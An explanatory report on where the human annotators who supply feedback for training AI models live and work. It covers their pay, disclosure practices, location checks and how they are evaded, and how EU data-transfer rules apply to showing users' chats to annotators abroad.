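# Data residency rules and the geography of human feedback labor

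## What is human feedback data, and why might an annotator's country matter?

Human feedback data consists of written examples and judgments that people supply to shape how an AI model behaves after its first training on text. Much of it comes from annotators, who are paid to write, compare, score or label data that developers use to train or test a model. Annotators work in Kenya, India, the Philippines, Venezuela, Madagascar, the United States and many other places. Wages and languages strongly influence where the work is done, and laws and contracts about where data may be kept and who may look at it may also play a part. Whether the annotators' countries affect the finished model is a separate and harder question.

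### From a prompt to a trained model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, but that alone does not make it an assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with a Meta model that had completed only this first stage of training. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model named George W. Bush, then continued with Jeb Bush, John McCain and scraps of web pages about gambling law and plant breeding. Tülu 3, a model that had been through the later stages, answered in two sentences and stopped.

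The standard account of those later stages comes from InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes among its sample prompts a request for five ideas to regain enthusiasm for one's career. This prompt is a useful example to follow through the process because sensible people could answer it quite differently.

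An annotator first reads a prompt and writes a good answer. The prompt and answer become one item of fine-tuning data, and the model learns to imitate the answer. If the annotator thinks a tired employee should ask for new duties before considering resignation, the model is trained to copy an answer that expresses that view. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts at this stage.

The partly trained model then produces several answers to the career prompt, and another annotator ranks them. OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (nine answers give 36), and preference data is the record of which answer in each pair the annotator judged better. The annotator judges each answer only against the others shown. Lambert points out that the model can still learn from the choice even when all the answers are wrong or all are right.

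These comparisons train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score that is higher if annotators would probably prefer it. The main model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This last step, for which OpenAI used 31,000 prompts, involves no human judgments. The reward model stands in for the annotators on questions they never saw, so the taste of a small team (OpenAI had about 40 annotators) can affect everything a model writes. OpenAI's annotators preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size.

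A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes the procedure as inferring one hidden reward function from preferences that are noisy and may differ between people. Using a single function is a problem if those preferences differ by country. If half the annotators favor the answer that suggests resigning and half favor the one that suggests patience, a single score cannot represent both groups. It will presumably fall somewhere between them or lean toward whichever group supplied more comparisons.

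Practice has changed since 2022. Developers of commercial systems rarely run the steps only once, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026); they keep updating the preference data, the reward models and the safety policies. Some methods skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the comparisons, but the training still depends on the annotators' choices. A bigger change is AI feedback, in which a model replaces the annotator and makes judgments by following written principles or a scoring guide. Lambert reports that model-written answers have largely displaced human-written ones as fine-tuning data, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. An annotator given the career prompt today is therefore more likely to rank answers to it than to write one. For preference data, academic experiments find that AI judgments do about as well as human ones, yet the leading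 laboratories still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. Nobody outside those laboratories knows how much of each kind their latest models use.

### Who employs the annotators

An AI company can recruit annotators itself. More often, it seems, it buys their work through an intermediary, and there are two main sorts.

An outsourcing firm employs annotators at its own sites and sells their work to developers. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), a study of such firms in India, describes full-time office staff who work through bulk contracts at companies that may employ thousands. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) notes that these firms charge significantly more per item than online alternatives, and that many buyers pay the higher price because they expect better data.

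The online alternative is the annotation platform, a website that distributes tasks to remote freelancers. Amazon Mechanical Turk, Appen and Clickworker are long-standing examples. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that companies, call centers and startups recruit some of the country's annotators, but most work through international platforms as independent providers.

The boundary between open marketplaces and firms has been blurring. In *Where does AI come from?*, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues (2025) studied annotation in France, Madagascar and Venezuela, with comparison countries around each, and gathered more than 3,600 questionnaires. The French platform where they began had launched as a local Mechanical Turk, then became more like a firm, organizing the work for its clients. They also report that companies with confidential data or valuable intellectual property tend to avoid open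 marketplaces, so secrecy was already pushing work toward particular employers before any data law applied.

The type of employer affects how easily anyone can know or control where the work happens. An outsourcing firm has a building and a payroll, and a contract can name the city. A platform can instead screen by location, admitting annotators to a task only if they live in or connect from chosen countries. *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market* (Okolo and Tano, 2024) describes how some African workers get around this sort of barrier with virtual private networks, which disguise where a connection comes from.

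Some annotators also don't know which company they work for. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop*, drawing on an investigation by The Verge, reports that Kenyan annotators on the platform Remotasks did not know it belonged to Scale AI, a large data supplier whose clients include OpenAI and Meta.

Short orders for preference data also give developers frequent chances to change supplier, and possibly country. Lambert describes a typical order as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and puts the price of a smaller contract at around half a million dollars.

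### Residency, localization, transfer and plain hiring

Suppose the career prompt came from a real user in one country and the annotator who would rank the answers is in Manila. Four factors might affect whether the prompt reaches that annotator, and writers on the subject often fail to distinguish them.

Data residency is a commitment, usually in a contract, to store or process data in a named country or region. A business customer might insist on it when buying an AI service, even if no law requires it. The exact wording matters because a promise that covers only the location of the servers doesn't settle whether someone in Manila may read a prompt on a screen.

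Data localization is a legal duty to store or process certain data inside a country. In the OECD paper *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez (2023) acknowledge that no definition is generally accepted. One definition they cite describes localization as forced "data-residency requirements", so it is easy to confuse these legal duties with contract terms. Counting only explicit duties, they found 96 measures in 40 countries by early 2023.

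These duties vary widely in strictness. British company law lets a firm keep its accounts abroad if a copy stays in the United Kingdom, and a rule like that would not keep annotation in the country. The Canadian province of New Brunswick requires public bodies to ensure that personal health information is stored and accessed only in Canada, with exceptions such as the patient's consent. Because that rule covers access, it would restrict where annotators could view the data. More than two thirds of the measures in the OECD count prohibit the data from leaving the country. But many of them cover particular material, such as bank, health or government records, and often would not apply to a stranger's question about job satisfaction.

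Limits on cross-border transfer instead set conditions on making personal data available to another organization in another country, and need not require anyone to keep data at home. Showing the data on a screen abroad can count as a transfer. China's 2022 rules on security assessments, as Del Giovane and colleagues summarize them, cover accessing or retrieving data from abroad as well as sending it there. European law has its own test. Some analysts call such limits a form of localization because they also encourage companies to keep data local, but the OECD's *Data localisation trends and challenges* suggests that the conditions privacy laws traditionally impose do not necessarily amount to localization. It seems right to separate the two here, because a company that meets a transfer condition can keep using annotators abroad, which a flat prohibition would not allow.

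Finally, an employer may choose where to hire annotators without any rule dictating the location. Privacy International puts pay at $10 to $25 an hour for annotators in the United States and as little as $2 in Kenya for the same type of work. Language also affects the choice. Tubaro and colleagues found French technology companies looking for annotators in Madagascar, a former French colony where 26% of people speak French, often as a second language. Spanish-language work draws on workers in Venezuela, where economic collapse drove many people onto the platforms. No one can infer anything about data protection law just from the fact that a Paris company has its annotation done in Antananarivo.

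### What "country" means for an annotator

An annotator's country can mean where they live, the passport they hold, the language they work in or the culture they grew up in. Data rules mostly depend on residence, and some security rules depend on nationality. Research on how people judge AI answers often uses country as a stand-in for language or culture. These categories don't all point to the same country for, say, a Malagasy annotator working in French for a Paris client.

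Ouyang and colleagues describe the InstructGPT annotators as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. In a voluntary survey with 19 respondents, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, with one respondent from each of seven other countries. Bangladesh is in South Asia, but the published ethnicity categories did not include "South Asian". More than half of the respondents chose "Southeast Asian", probably including the Bangladeshis, for whom it was the closest option. Although this is one of the better-documented teams in the field, its published figures do not establish where its members lived or which culture they would have identified with.

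The law can also stop a developer from selecting annotators directly for the traits it wants. OpenAI wanted a team alert to what different groups find offensive, but "for legal reasons" it could not hire contractors by demographic criteria. Instead, it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging.

### The chain from rule to model

Data rules can alter a model's values only if four things hold: rules or wages determine where the work is done, the location determines who does it, those people judge answers differently from the people who would otherwise have done the work, and the model learns the difference. Any of these steps can fail, but people often assume all four, probably because each is plausible.

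A rule about users' data can move only the work that involves users' data. In OpenAI's project, the annotators themselves wrote 89% of the prompts in the fine-tuning training set, so such a rule would have applied to little of that work. Customers supplied 80% of the prompts in the reward model's training set, but OpenAI had filtered out prompts containing personally identifying information. Wage differences can move work whether or not it involves users' data. A Kenyan annotator quoted by Privacy International saw tasks dry up as the work moved to cheaper countries such as Nepal and the Philippines.

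Moving the work to another country may also change the kind of people who do it less than the distance would imply, because annotators aren't representative of the general population in any country. About three quarters of the InstructGPT respondents were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. A researcher at the ADM+S Centre, an Australian institute that studies automated decision-making, gave a similar description of ten annotators in China and Australia, based on early interviews. They were young and digitally literate, and insecure job markets had pushed them into the work. If offices in Nairobi and Ohio both recruit English-speaking graduates in their twenties, surveys of Kenyan and American national opinion are a poor guide to how the two offices would rank answers to the career prompt.

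Annotators often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but we can't tell from that figure whether the disagreements reflected nationality, personal taste or tiredness. Annotators also work under instructions, which can override their own views. Okolo and Tano give the example of annotators abroad who must sort people by American racial categories that make little sense where they live. Lambert considers it an open question whether professional annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

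There is some early evidence against a strong effect at the last step, where a model learns from annotators' judgments. OpenAI split its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%, so little of what they learned was specific to the annotators they trained on. But OpenAI does not report dividing the groups by country, and all the annotators had passed the same hiring screen, so the test could easily have missed a national difference. Because of cost, most comparisons were also judged by only one annotator, which makes it hard to tell a cultural difference from an individual mistake.

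AI feedback takes the annotator out of many comparisons, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cautions that the judging model may pass on its own biases. Some of those biases could have come from the annotators who trained it.

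## Who gives the feedback, and where do they live?

No one outside the leading AI companies can look up which countries their annotators live in. The public evidence consists of a few research papers from 2020 to 2022, an academic index that scores companies on openness, some surveys of annotators and thousands of job advertisements. It gives a fair idea of the workforce as a whole but very little information about the team behind any particular model.

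### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed early on

OpenAI published its annotators' nationalities at least twice, first in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which describes training models to write summaries that people prefer. Of the annotators who answered an optional survey, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. In the InstructGPT survey two years later, Filipinos and Bangladeshis each outnumbered Americans. Far too few people answered to show that work was moving to Asia. The InstructGPT percentages fit 18 answers to the nationality question, which would make four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis and three Americans, and the table leaves out more than half of the team.

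Writers still rely on this table, presumably because little else is available. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes OpenAI's annotators, in the present tense, as mostly Filipino and Bangladeshi, and puts those two nationalities at half of all OpenAI's crowd workers. The survey shows only that about eight of the 18 respondents, all from one project that ended by early 2022, held those nationalities.

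How OpenAI picked the team may also have made nationality matter less. Ouyang and colleagues recruited candidates through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI, then had them flag sensitive text and rank answers. The researchers compared the results with their own choices, with a rough cutoff at 75% agreement. A Bangladeshi candidate who passed already ranked answers much as OpenAI's researchers did. Such a screen would tend to narrow national differences before training began, though OpenAI didn't report how many candidates from each country failed it.

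Anthropic's first large set of preference data came mostly from the United States. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how the company invited US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who held Amazon's "master" qualification. The company also used freelancers from Upwork, but the paper doesn't give their countries. Mechanical Turk supplied about 80% of the data, which came to roughly 160,000 comparisons. When Anthropic reviewed its most prolific annotators, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data collected by then.

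Anthropic had also tried opening the tasks to Mechanical Turk workers in other countries, and judged the quality "considerably lower". According to a footnote, this impression came from spot checks, not a systematic study. The company generally checked how well people wrote and how varied their conversations with the model were. Those criteria favor fluent English, and they don't show whether annotators abroad were any worse at choosing between two answers. Even the American team agreed with Anthropic's own researchers only about 63% of the time. As far as the paper shows, Anthropic stayed in the United States because of this impression of quality, and not because of privacy law.

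### What current model reports leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an academic project that scores AI companies on how much they tell the public. Its first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), had a separate indicator for the geography of annotation, and a company could earn the point with a best-effort, country-level description. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) recall in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that all ten companies in the first edition were opaque about the labor behind their data. Some improved in 2024, partly by clarifying that they used no human labor.

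The 2025 edition scored 13 companies on their flagship models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. A single indicator now covers where annotators are located, how they are paid and what protections they have, for a company's five largest sources of new human-written data. IBM met it, along with every other indicator about how it built its model. xAI, Mistral and Midjourney met none of the 12 indicators on how they acquired data, which include this one. OpenAI met one of the 12 and Anthropic met three.

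IBM's point on the index doesn't guarantee a list of countries, either, because a company can also earn credit by admitting it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier who has it. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, partly because the test was harder. Wan and colleagues had replaced more than half of the indicators and made several others stricter.

When companies do write about annotators, they tend to write about standards. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude 4 said that the company engages annotators through data work platforms and expects those platforms to offer fair pay and safe conditions regardless of location, but it named no countries. The habit seems to have continued into 2026, when Wilson, Mair and colleagues observed in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* that the social costs of data, including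 labor, are seldom reported.

Academic researchers don't reliably report where annotators live either. Annotators also write and check the tests that developers use to compare models, and *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) covers 29 papers on such tests. Seventeen gave no demographic information about annotators. Four named a country or region, always the United States, Canada or North America. Reported nationality can also be hard to interpret. *Who Annotates in NLP* (2026), an assessment of reporting practices from 2018 to 2025, treats nationality as country of birth, but annotators may live or vote elsewhere.

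Fuller disclosure is possible, at least on a small scale. *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender, had nine annotators, three nationals each of India, Kenya and Nigeria, who judged comments from their own countries. The researchers published the pay rates but withheld some personal details because readers could identify individuals in groups of three. A company with thousands of annotators could publish totals by country without that problem, but it might have commercial reasons not to, such as hiding its suppliers from competitors.

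### Where the work is now

The broadest recent map is GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report that the Aapti Institute, a research group, wrote for Germany's development agency. It puts India, the Philippines and Kenya at the center of the lower-paid work. India offers a mature outsourcing industry, widespread English and more graduates than its economy can absorb. Pakistan and Bangladesh also supply many annotators. In the Philippines the work grew out of call centers, and Indonesia, Vietnam and Malaysia have followed a similar path. Nairobi is the best-known African hub, with others in Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa. In Latin America, Argentina is a large supplier alongside Venezuela, for similar economic reasons. (China has labeling bases of its own.)

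This describes data work in general, including drawing boxes around pedestrians for self-driving cars and removing violent posts from social media, neither of which teaches a chatbot which answer to prefer. The Kenyan survey by Wilson and colleagues gives some sense of the proportions. Of 134 respondents, 120 labeled data, 67 moderated content and 33 verified user preferences, and many did more than one of these. Only about a quarter reported work that sounds like preference data.

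In the same survey, 51 respondents reported having worked directly for OpenAI and 35 for Meta. Some may have worked through intermediaries instead, since AI companies usually buy this work that way and, as the Remotasks case showed, annotators can be wrong about who is behind a platform. Outsourcing firms certainly connect annotators with AI companies. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, describes the Nairobi offices of one such firm, Sama, a San Francisco company that has contracted with Meta and OpenAI. Nearly everyone he talked to in Kenya had done annotation or moderation or knew someone who had.

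New sources of labor keep appearing. According to GIZ, Uber now offers its American drivers small digital tasks, such as recording voice samples, and in September 2025 it began a pilot in 12 Indian cities that lets drivers label data between rides. Uber has a good idea of where its drivers are, which is unusual for annotators.

### What annotators earn

Comparable pay figures are scarce, and the surveys that exist reached people through unions and worker groups. Wilson and colleagues sent their questionnaire in December 2025 to a messaging channel run by a Kenyan workers' collective. The most common pay band was $200 to $300 a month, chosen by 42 of the 134 respondents, against a national average of $540. About half worked between 40 and 60 hours a week. Someone in that pay band working those hours would earn between about 75 cents and $1.75 an hour. Respondents who worked longer hours or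 had more experience tended to earn more, but those exposed to graphic material every day did not.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America, covers the United States and is based on a survey of 160 annotators and 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and most were not paid for that time. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer, and a quarter relied on public assistance.

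The union concludes that American annotators face conditions similar to those in poorer countries. Its evidence on insecurity is good, but the gap in hourly pay is still roughly tenfold. Privacy International's figures and 2023 news reports, repeated by GIZ, about people working on ChatGPT show a broadly similar gap. People who join a workers' collective or answer a union's survey may be unhappier than their colleagues, so both samples could overstate the hardship. That bias seems less likely to explain a tenfold difference in pay, because the two groups were recruited in much the same way.

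The best-known evidence on the Philippines comes from journalism. In 2023 *The Washington Post* interviewed 36 current and former Remotasks freelancers there, and 34 said the platform had delayed, reduced or canceled payments. Advertised rates for platform work are therefore only a rough guide to what people take home.

### The turn to specialists

A second, far better paid labor market has developed alongside this one. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters offering attorneys that rate to teach and grade models. Firms in this market include Mercor, Surge AI, Turing and Scale AI, which recruits through the Outlier platform.

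The demand comes from a limit of ordinary preference data. A Chinese-language feature, 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"), explains this limit by comparison with programming. A computer can check whether code runs, so a model can improve by trial and error. No such check exists for financial analysis or advertising copy, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to describe in detail what good work looks like.

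The feature follows Katya, a former content marketer who blames ChatGPT for the loss of her work. On her first project for Mercor, she joined several hundred people who invented questions a user might ask, wrote an ideal answer to each and listed the criteria that made it ideal. One task took hours, and the customer, whom her managers called only "the client", canceled the project within days. Her next job was to grade conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be Malaysians or Vietnamese practicing English. She scored the chatbot on how well it followed instructions and whether its tone was appropriate.

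A specialist's list of criteria can have more influence than a single comparison because a model can apply it to any number of answers. One person's idea of an appropriate tone or a sound contract can then shape many more judgments than that person makes. Professional knowledge is also often specific to a country. An American lawyer's criteria for a good legal memo presumably assume American law, whatever the lawyer's personal values.

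Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes them as a mix of laid-off office workers, underemployed writers, people with full-time jobs who want extra income, and new graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work. Job insecurity appears to draw people in richer countries to annotation, as it does young graduates in Nairobi.

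Job advertisements are the best evidence of where these specialists must live. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, which collects listings from dozens of platforms, had 4,968 open roles on December 5, 2026. Nearly all (96%) were remote, but only 18% were open to applicants anywhere in the world. The median of the 3,262 advertised rates was $50 an hour. One role, checking the work of AI coding agents for up to $100 an hour, is open to people in 16 countries, ten of them in Europe and none in Africa or Asia. Another, judging AI-written sales proposals and marketing campaigns, is open only in Canada and the United States.

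Geography explains only part of the spread in pay. According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, Surge AI advertises a median of $300 an hour for law, medicine and finance, while Welo Data advertises $12, partly because the two hire in different countries. But among roles open to US residents alone, rates in the same fields still range from $24 to $300. These are advertised rates, which don't reflect how many hours anyone gets, and the site doesn't cover people on an outsourcing firm's payroll in Manila. The listings show that platforms are advertising thousands of better-paid roles, many of which annotators in Kenya or the Philippines cannot openly take, but they don't establish that most feedback now comes from rich countries.

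The buyers are spreading out geographically as well. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* cites two people who know of Mercor's plan to open an office in Asia and seek customers there, including Chinese model developers. If those developers become customers, professionals recruited by an American company could be setting the standards for Chinese models.

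### What moves the work, apart from data rules

Employers pay some Americans $15 an hour for work that Kenyans do for a tenth of that, so wages alone don't decide who gets the work. Language also matters. Ouyang and colleagues estimated that at least 96% of the InstructGPT data was in English, which favored countries with many English speakers but didn't limit the work to rich ones. Credentials further restrict who can do some tasks, since a hospital doctor who can grade advice written for American patients probably trained or practiced in the United States. Unemployment, by contrast, keeps many people available for low-wage work. Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67% among Kenyans aged 15 to 34.

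Lawsuits add a cost beyond the hourly rate. Koebler reports that former workers have repeatedly sued Sama over low pay and psychological harm. In 2024 a Kenyan appeal court allowed former moderators to pursue Meta itself over its contract with Sama. A foreign buyer that can be sued in Kenya has a reason to look elsewhere, or to use freelancers who are harder to organize. Sama gave up content moderation in 2023 and kept its annotation business. It is not publicly known whether any developer has moved preference work out of Kenya for fear of a lawsuit.

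Employment law probably affects the type of contract annotators get more than the country where developers hire them. GIZ describes Kenyan firms that set contracts to expire just before staff would qualify for regular benefits, and South Asian platforms that classify annotators as independent contractors, which puts them outside minimum-wage law. *Data Work in Egypt* points out that Egypt's 2025 labor law still relies on the traditional definitions of employer and employee, so it gives people who annotate through platforms no minimum wage or social protection. Gaps like these keep the work cheap, but they exist in so many countries that they can't do much to explain why a developer would choose one over another.

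The European Union is trying to close the gap on its own territory with the Platform Work Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2, 2026. Those laws must presume that a person is an employee if the facts show that a platform directs and controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. The directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides. It applies wherever the platform has its headquarters, as long as the person works in the EU and the platform uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. A San Francisco company that uses an AI to interview an engineer in Poland, installs monitoring software on her computer and assigns her tasks could plausibly fall under it.

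That might make European specialists more expensive and push some of the work to Britain or Canada. It might equally lead platforms to loosen their control or hire through local companies that act as the formal employer. The deadline passed only days ago, so it is too early to know. Global rules are further off. In June 2025, delegates to the International Labour Organization decided that a new standard on platform work should be a convention, and the final text was due for discussion a year later. An ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification usually takes years.

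In March 2024, Scale AI's platform Remotasks told annotators in Kenya that it was ending its operations there, and people in Nigeria and Pakistan also lost access around that time. The news site Rest of World reported that the company gave no explanation. Data protection concerns, fraud, or cheaper labor in Asia could each explain the decision, but the public evidence doesn't settle the question. The decision changed who could judge answers for Scale AI's customers within days, much faster than legislation usually does.

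### How far can a location record be trusted?

A platform that sells American judgments has to decide who counts as being in America. The simplest way is to ask people where they live. The platform can also look up the country of their internet connection, check an identity document against a live video, or require a local bank account. One worker, Katya, had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software before she could start at Mercor.

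An identity document shows who opened the account, and a bank account shows where the money goes. An IP address shows where the traffic seems to come from, but a virtual private network (VPN) can change it. Platforms can block known VPN addresses, so some people route their traffic through a household connection in the right country, which is harder to detect.

Account rental gets around more of the checks. Someone who lives in the United States passes the identity check, then lets another person do the tasks in exchange for a fee or a share of the earnings. If the second person controls a computer in the owner's home, the connection also appears to come from the United States. The platform then records the account holder's location instead of the annotator's. Based on the figures above, an annotator in Nairobi earning $1.50 an hour could give up half of a $50 hourly rate to rent an account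 and still earn more than 16 times as much.

The best measurements come from social scientists who recruit people on Mechanical Turk for surveys. Ryan Kennedy and colleagues reviewed 38 such studies and reported in 2020 that people had been using rented servers to get into surveys they weren't eligible for. The practice had recently increased, and these respondents gave particularly poor answers. Douglas Ahler, Carolyn Roush and Gaurav Sood ran three surveys on the site between 2018 and 2020 and judged 25% to 35% of the data to be of dubious quality. That range includes joke answers and carelessness as well as false locations, so it isn't a rate of location fraud. Suspicious connections, used to evade the location rules or take a survey more than once, fell by almost half over the period but remained more common than on other survey platforms.

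These rates may not hold for preference data. A survey takes minutes and pays little, and the researcher never meets the respondent. Anthropic exchanged messages with its main annotators for months and read their writing, which would have exposed many impostors. But specialist work pays enough to justify a much more careful deception, and the companies that sell it don't seem to publish how often they catch impostors. A single rented account could also matter more when a few people do most of the work. If about 20 people produce 80% of a dataset, each supplies around 4% of it on average.

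Mislabeled locations tend to make countries look more alike than they are. Suppose 60% of Americans and 50% of Indians would prefer the blunter of two answers, and a fifth of the annotators in the "American" group are really in India. The group's result will be 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50, or 58%, so the measured gap shrinks from ten points to eight. In general, if a share *f* of one group really belongs to the other, the measured difference is (1 − *f*) times the true one. Hurried work adds noise, and a person posing as an American may also try to guess what an American would choose, which would hide the difference further.

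A developer that restricts its tasks to the United States may believe its model has learned American preferences, even though some of the judgments came from Kenya, India or Venezuela. An outsourcing firm's office is better evidence of where the work is done, but the client still has to know which office is doing it. Annotators' representatives in Africa told GIZ's researchers that layers of subcontracting often make it hard to tell who is responsible for their wages.

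## When may a European user's data be shown to an annotator abroad?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, allows a company to show a European user's chat to an annotator in Kenya only under certain conditions. The company must be allowed to train a model on the chat, whoever reads it, and must also be allowed to make the chat available to an organization outside Europe. People often confuse these two requirements. Suppose a nurse in Lyon asks a chatbot for five ideas to regain enthusiasm for her career, and mentions her hospital and her depression. Even if the company has a sound legal basis for training on her message, it may have no right to show it to someone in Nairobi.

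### The test for a transfer

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to "third countries", meaning those outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but it doesn't define a transfer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national privacy regulators sit, has supplied a test. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023), a flow of data is a transfer only if it meets all three of these conditions:

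1. The sender is subject to the GDPR for that particular use of the data.
2. The sender transmits the data to a different organization, or makes it available in some other way.
3. The recipient is in a third country, whether or not the GDPR also applies to it.

The sender and the recipient must each be what the GDPR calls a controller or a processor. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on a controller's behalf. An AI developer that hires an outsourcing firm to rank its users' chats is normally the controller, and the firm is normally a processor.

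Data can be made available without a copy being sent. The EDPB's examples are creating an account for someone and granting access rights to an existing one. It also counts remote access from a third country, even if the data only appears on a screen there. Annotation usually works this way. An annotator in Nairobi logs in to a website and views the data there, without receiving a file.

The guidelines aren't legislation, and a court could disagree with them. The EDPB concedes that the missing definition creates legal uncertainty and that there is little case law. It cites a 2003 judgment, under an older directive, in which the court found no transfer when someone published personal data on a website hosted in the EU. But the regulators who would investigate a company agreed on this test, so ignoring it would be a considerable risk.

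### Four ways a prompt can reach an annotator

Suppose a German company runs the chatbot, keeps the nurse's chat on a server in Frankfurt and gives an outsourcing firm in Nairobi a login. This is a transfer because the company is subject to the GDPR, the firm is a separate organization, and the firm is in Kenya. The EDPB also considers it a transfer when a foreign company accesses data held in the EU to provide technical support. A developer can therefore make transfers even if it keeps all its data in Frankfurt.

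A European intermediary doesn't change this. If the German company hires a French vendor, and the vendor gives the Nairobi firm access, the vendor makes the transfer but the German company is also responsible for it. Because the industry has many layers of subcontracting, a developer may be liable for a transfer to an office it has never heard of.

A US developer that has no European office but offers its chatbot to people in the EU is in a different position. The EDPB's Example 2 describes a parallel case, in which Maria, a woman in Italy, orders a dress from a foreign online shop that targets European customers. When Maria gives the shop her address herself, this is not a transfer, because she is a private individual and neither a controller nor a processor. The GDPR still governs what the shop does with the address, and if the shop then passes her details to a contractor outside Europe,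 it makes a transfer.

Likewise, the nurse's message to San Francisco would not be a transfer, but the developer would make one by passing it to an outsourcing firm. This applies even if the developer hires a firm in Ohio, because the EDPB applies the rules to recipients "in the same or another third country", though the developer may find the conditions easier to meet in Ohio than in Nairobi.

Many large American developers serve Europeans through an Irish subsidiary. The transfer rules then already apply when a chat is sent to California, because companies in the same group can count as separate organizations. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of an Irish subsidiary whose foreign parent stores its personnel records.

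The answer changes if a company uses its own staff. George, in another of the examples, works for a Polish company and opens its databases from his laptop while on a business trip outside Europe. Because he is part of the company, no second organization receives the data, so there is no transfer. The same would apply if George spent the trip ranking chatbot answers. His employer must still protect the data and consider the laws of the country he is visiting. It may have to forbid staff to take laptops to some countries, or even conclude that doing the work there would be unlawful.

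That reasoning depends on George's employment, not on the length of his trip. It would probably also cover an annotator who lives in Nairobi and is employed directly by the Polish company, although the EDPB doesn't discuss such a case. If the company employed her through a Kenyan subsidiary, the subsidiary would probably count as a separate organization. A freelancer might count as one too, because a self-employed person can be a processor.

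Finally, the annotator abroad may write the prompt herself. If she invents a question from a tired nurse and ranks four answers to it, she sees no user's data, so the transfer rules have nothing to restrict. The rules might still matter if she writes about a real person or the model's answer contains facts about one. The GDPR can also protect the annotator's own data. For example, a European annotation platform that sends its Kenyan freelancers' names and performance scores to a developer in California is making a transfer, even though the freelancers are outside Europe.

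So the transfer rules favor employees over contractors, as well as some countries over others. If a San Francisco developer collects a chat directly from the nurse, its own staff can read it without any transfer, but a contractor's staff across the street could see it only under the transfer rules. No developer seems to have disclosed bringing annotation in-house for this reason.

### The lawful routes and what they cost

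An adequacy decision is the easiest ground for a transfer. The European Commission adopted one for Brazil on January 27, 2026. Companies can now send personal data there without additional safeguards, according to Gibson Dunn's *Europe* (2026), a law firm's monthly update. A developer using annotators in São Paulo would still need a legal basis for the training, a contract with the outsourcing firm and adequate security.

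The main drawback of this route is a smaller choice of countries. Argentina has had an adequacy decision since 2003, but Kenya has none. A developer that wants English-language judgments at Kenyan wages can't easily get them in São Paulo or Buenos Aires.

For other countries, the usual route is standard contractual clauses, which are model terms from the European Commission that bind the recipient to European standards of protection. Signing them is probably the easiest step. The sender must also assess whether the data would have protection "essentially equivalent" to what it has in the EU, given such things as the local government's powers to demand it. If the protection would fall short, the sender must add further measures. If those aren't enough, the sender must suspend or stop the transfer, as the EU's Court of Justice held in 2020 in a case about Facebook.

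Those further measures are hard to find for annotation. A company that only stores backups abroad can encrypt them and keep the key in Europe, so a foreign government couldn't read them. That doesn't work for annotation, because the annotator has to read the text. The developer can remove names, show one chat at a time, block copying and ban phones from the office. These steps make leaks by staff less likely, but apart from removing names, they do little to protect the data from a government that demands access.

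No public figures seem to exist on what such an assessment costs an annotation project. The delay may matter more than the legal fees, because orders for preference data are short. A developer that moved each order to a new country would need a new assessment each time, and an annotation platform with freelancers in 40 countries might need 40. If so, the rules would tend to favor a large outsourcing firm with one site and an assessment already on file. This is an inference from how the rules work, and nobody appears to have measured it.

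The clauses also fit some annotation work badly. The Commission wrote its 2021 set for recipients that the GDPR doesn't cover. But a Nairobi firm that handles European chats for a US developer may be subject to the GDPR, because its work relates to what the developer offers European customers. The EDPB called for a new set of clauses for such recipients, and the Commission said it was preparing one. Companies can write their own clauses instead, but a regulator has to approve them.

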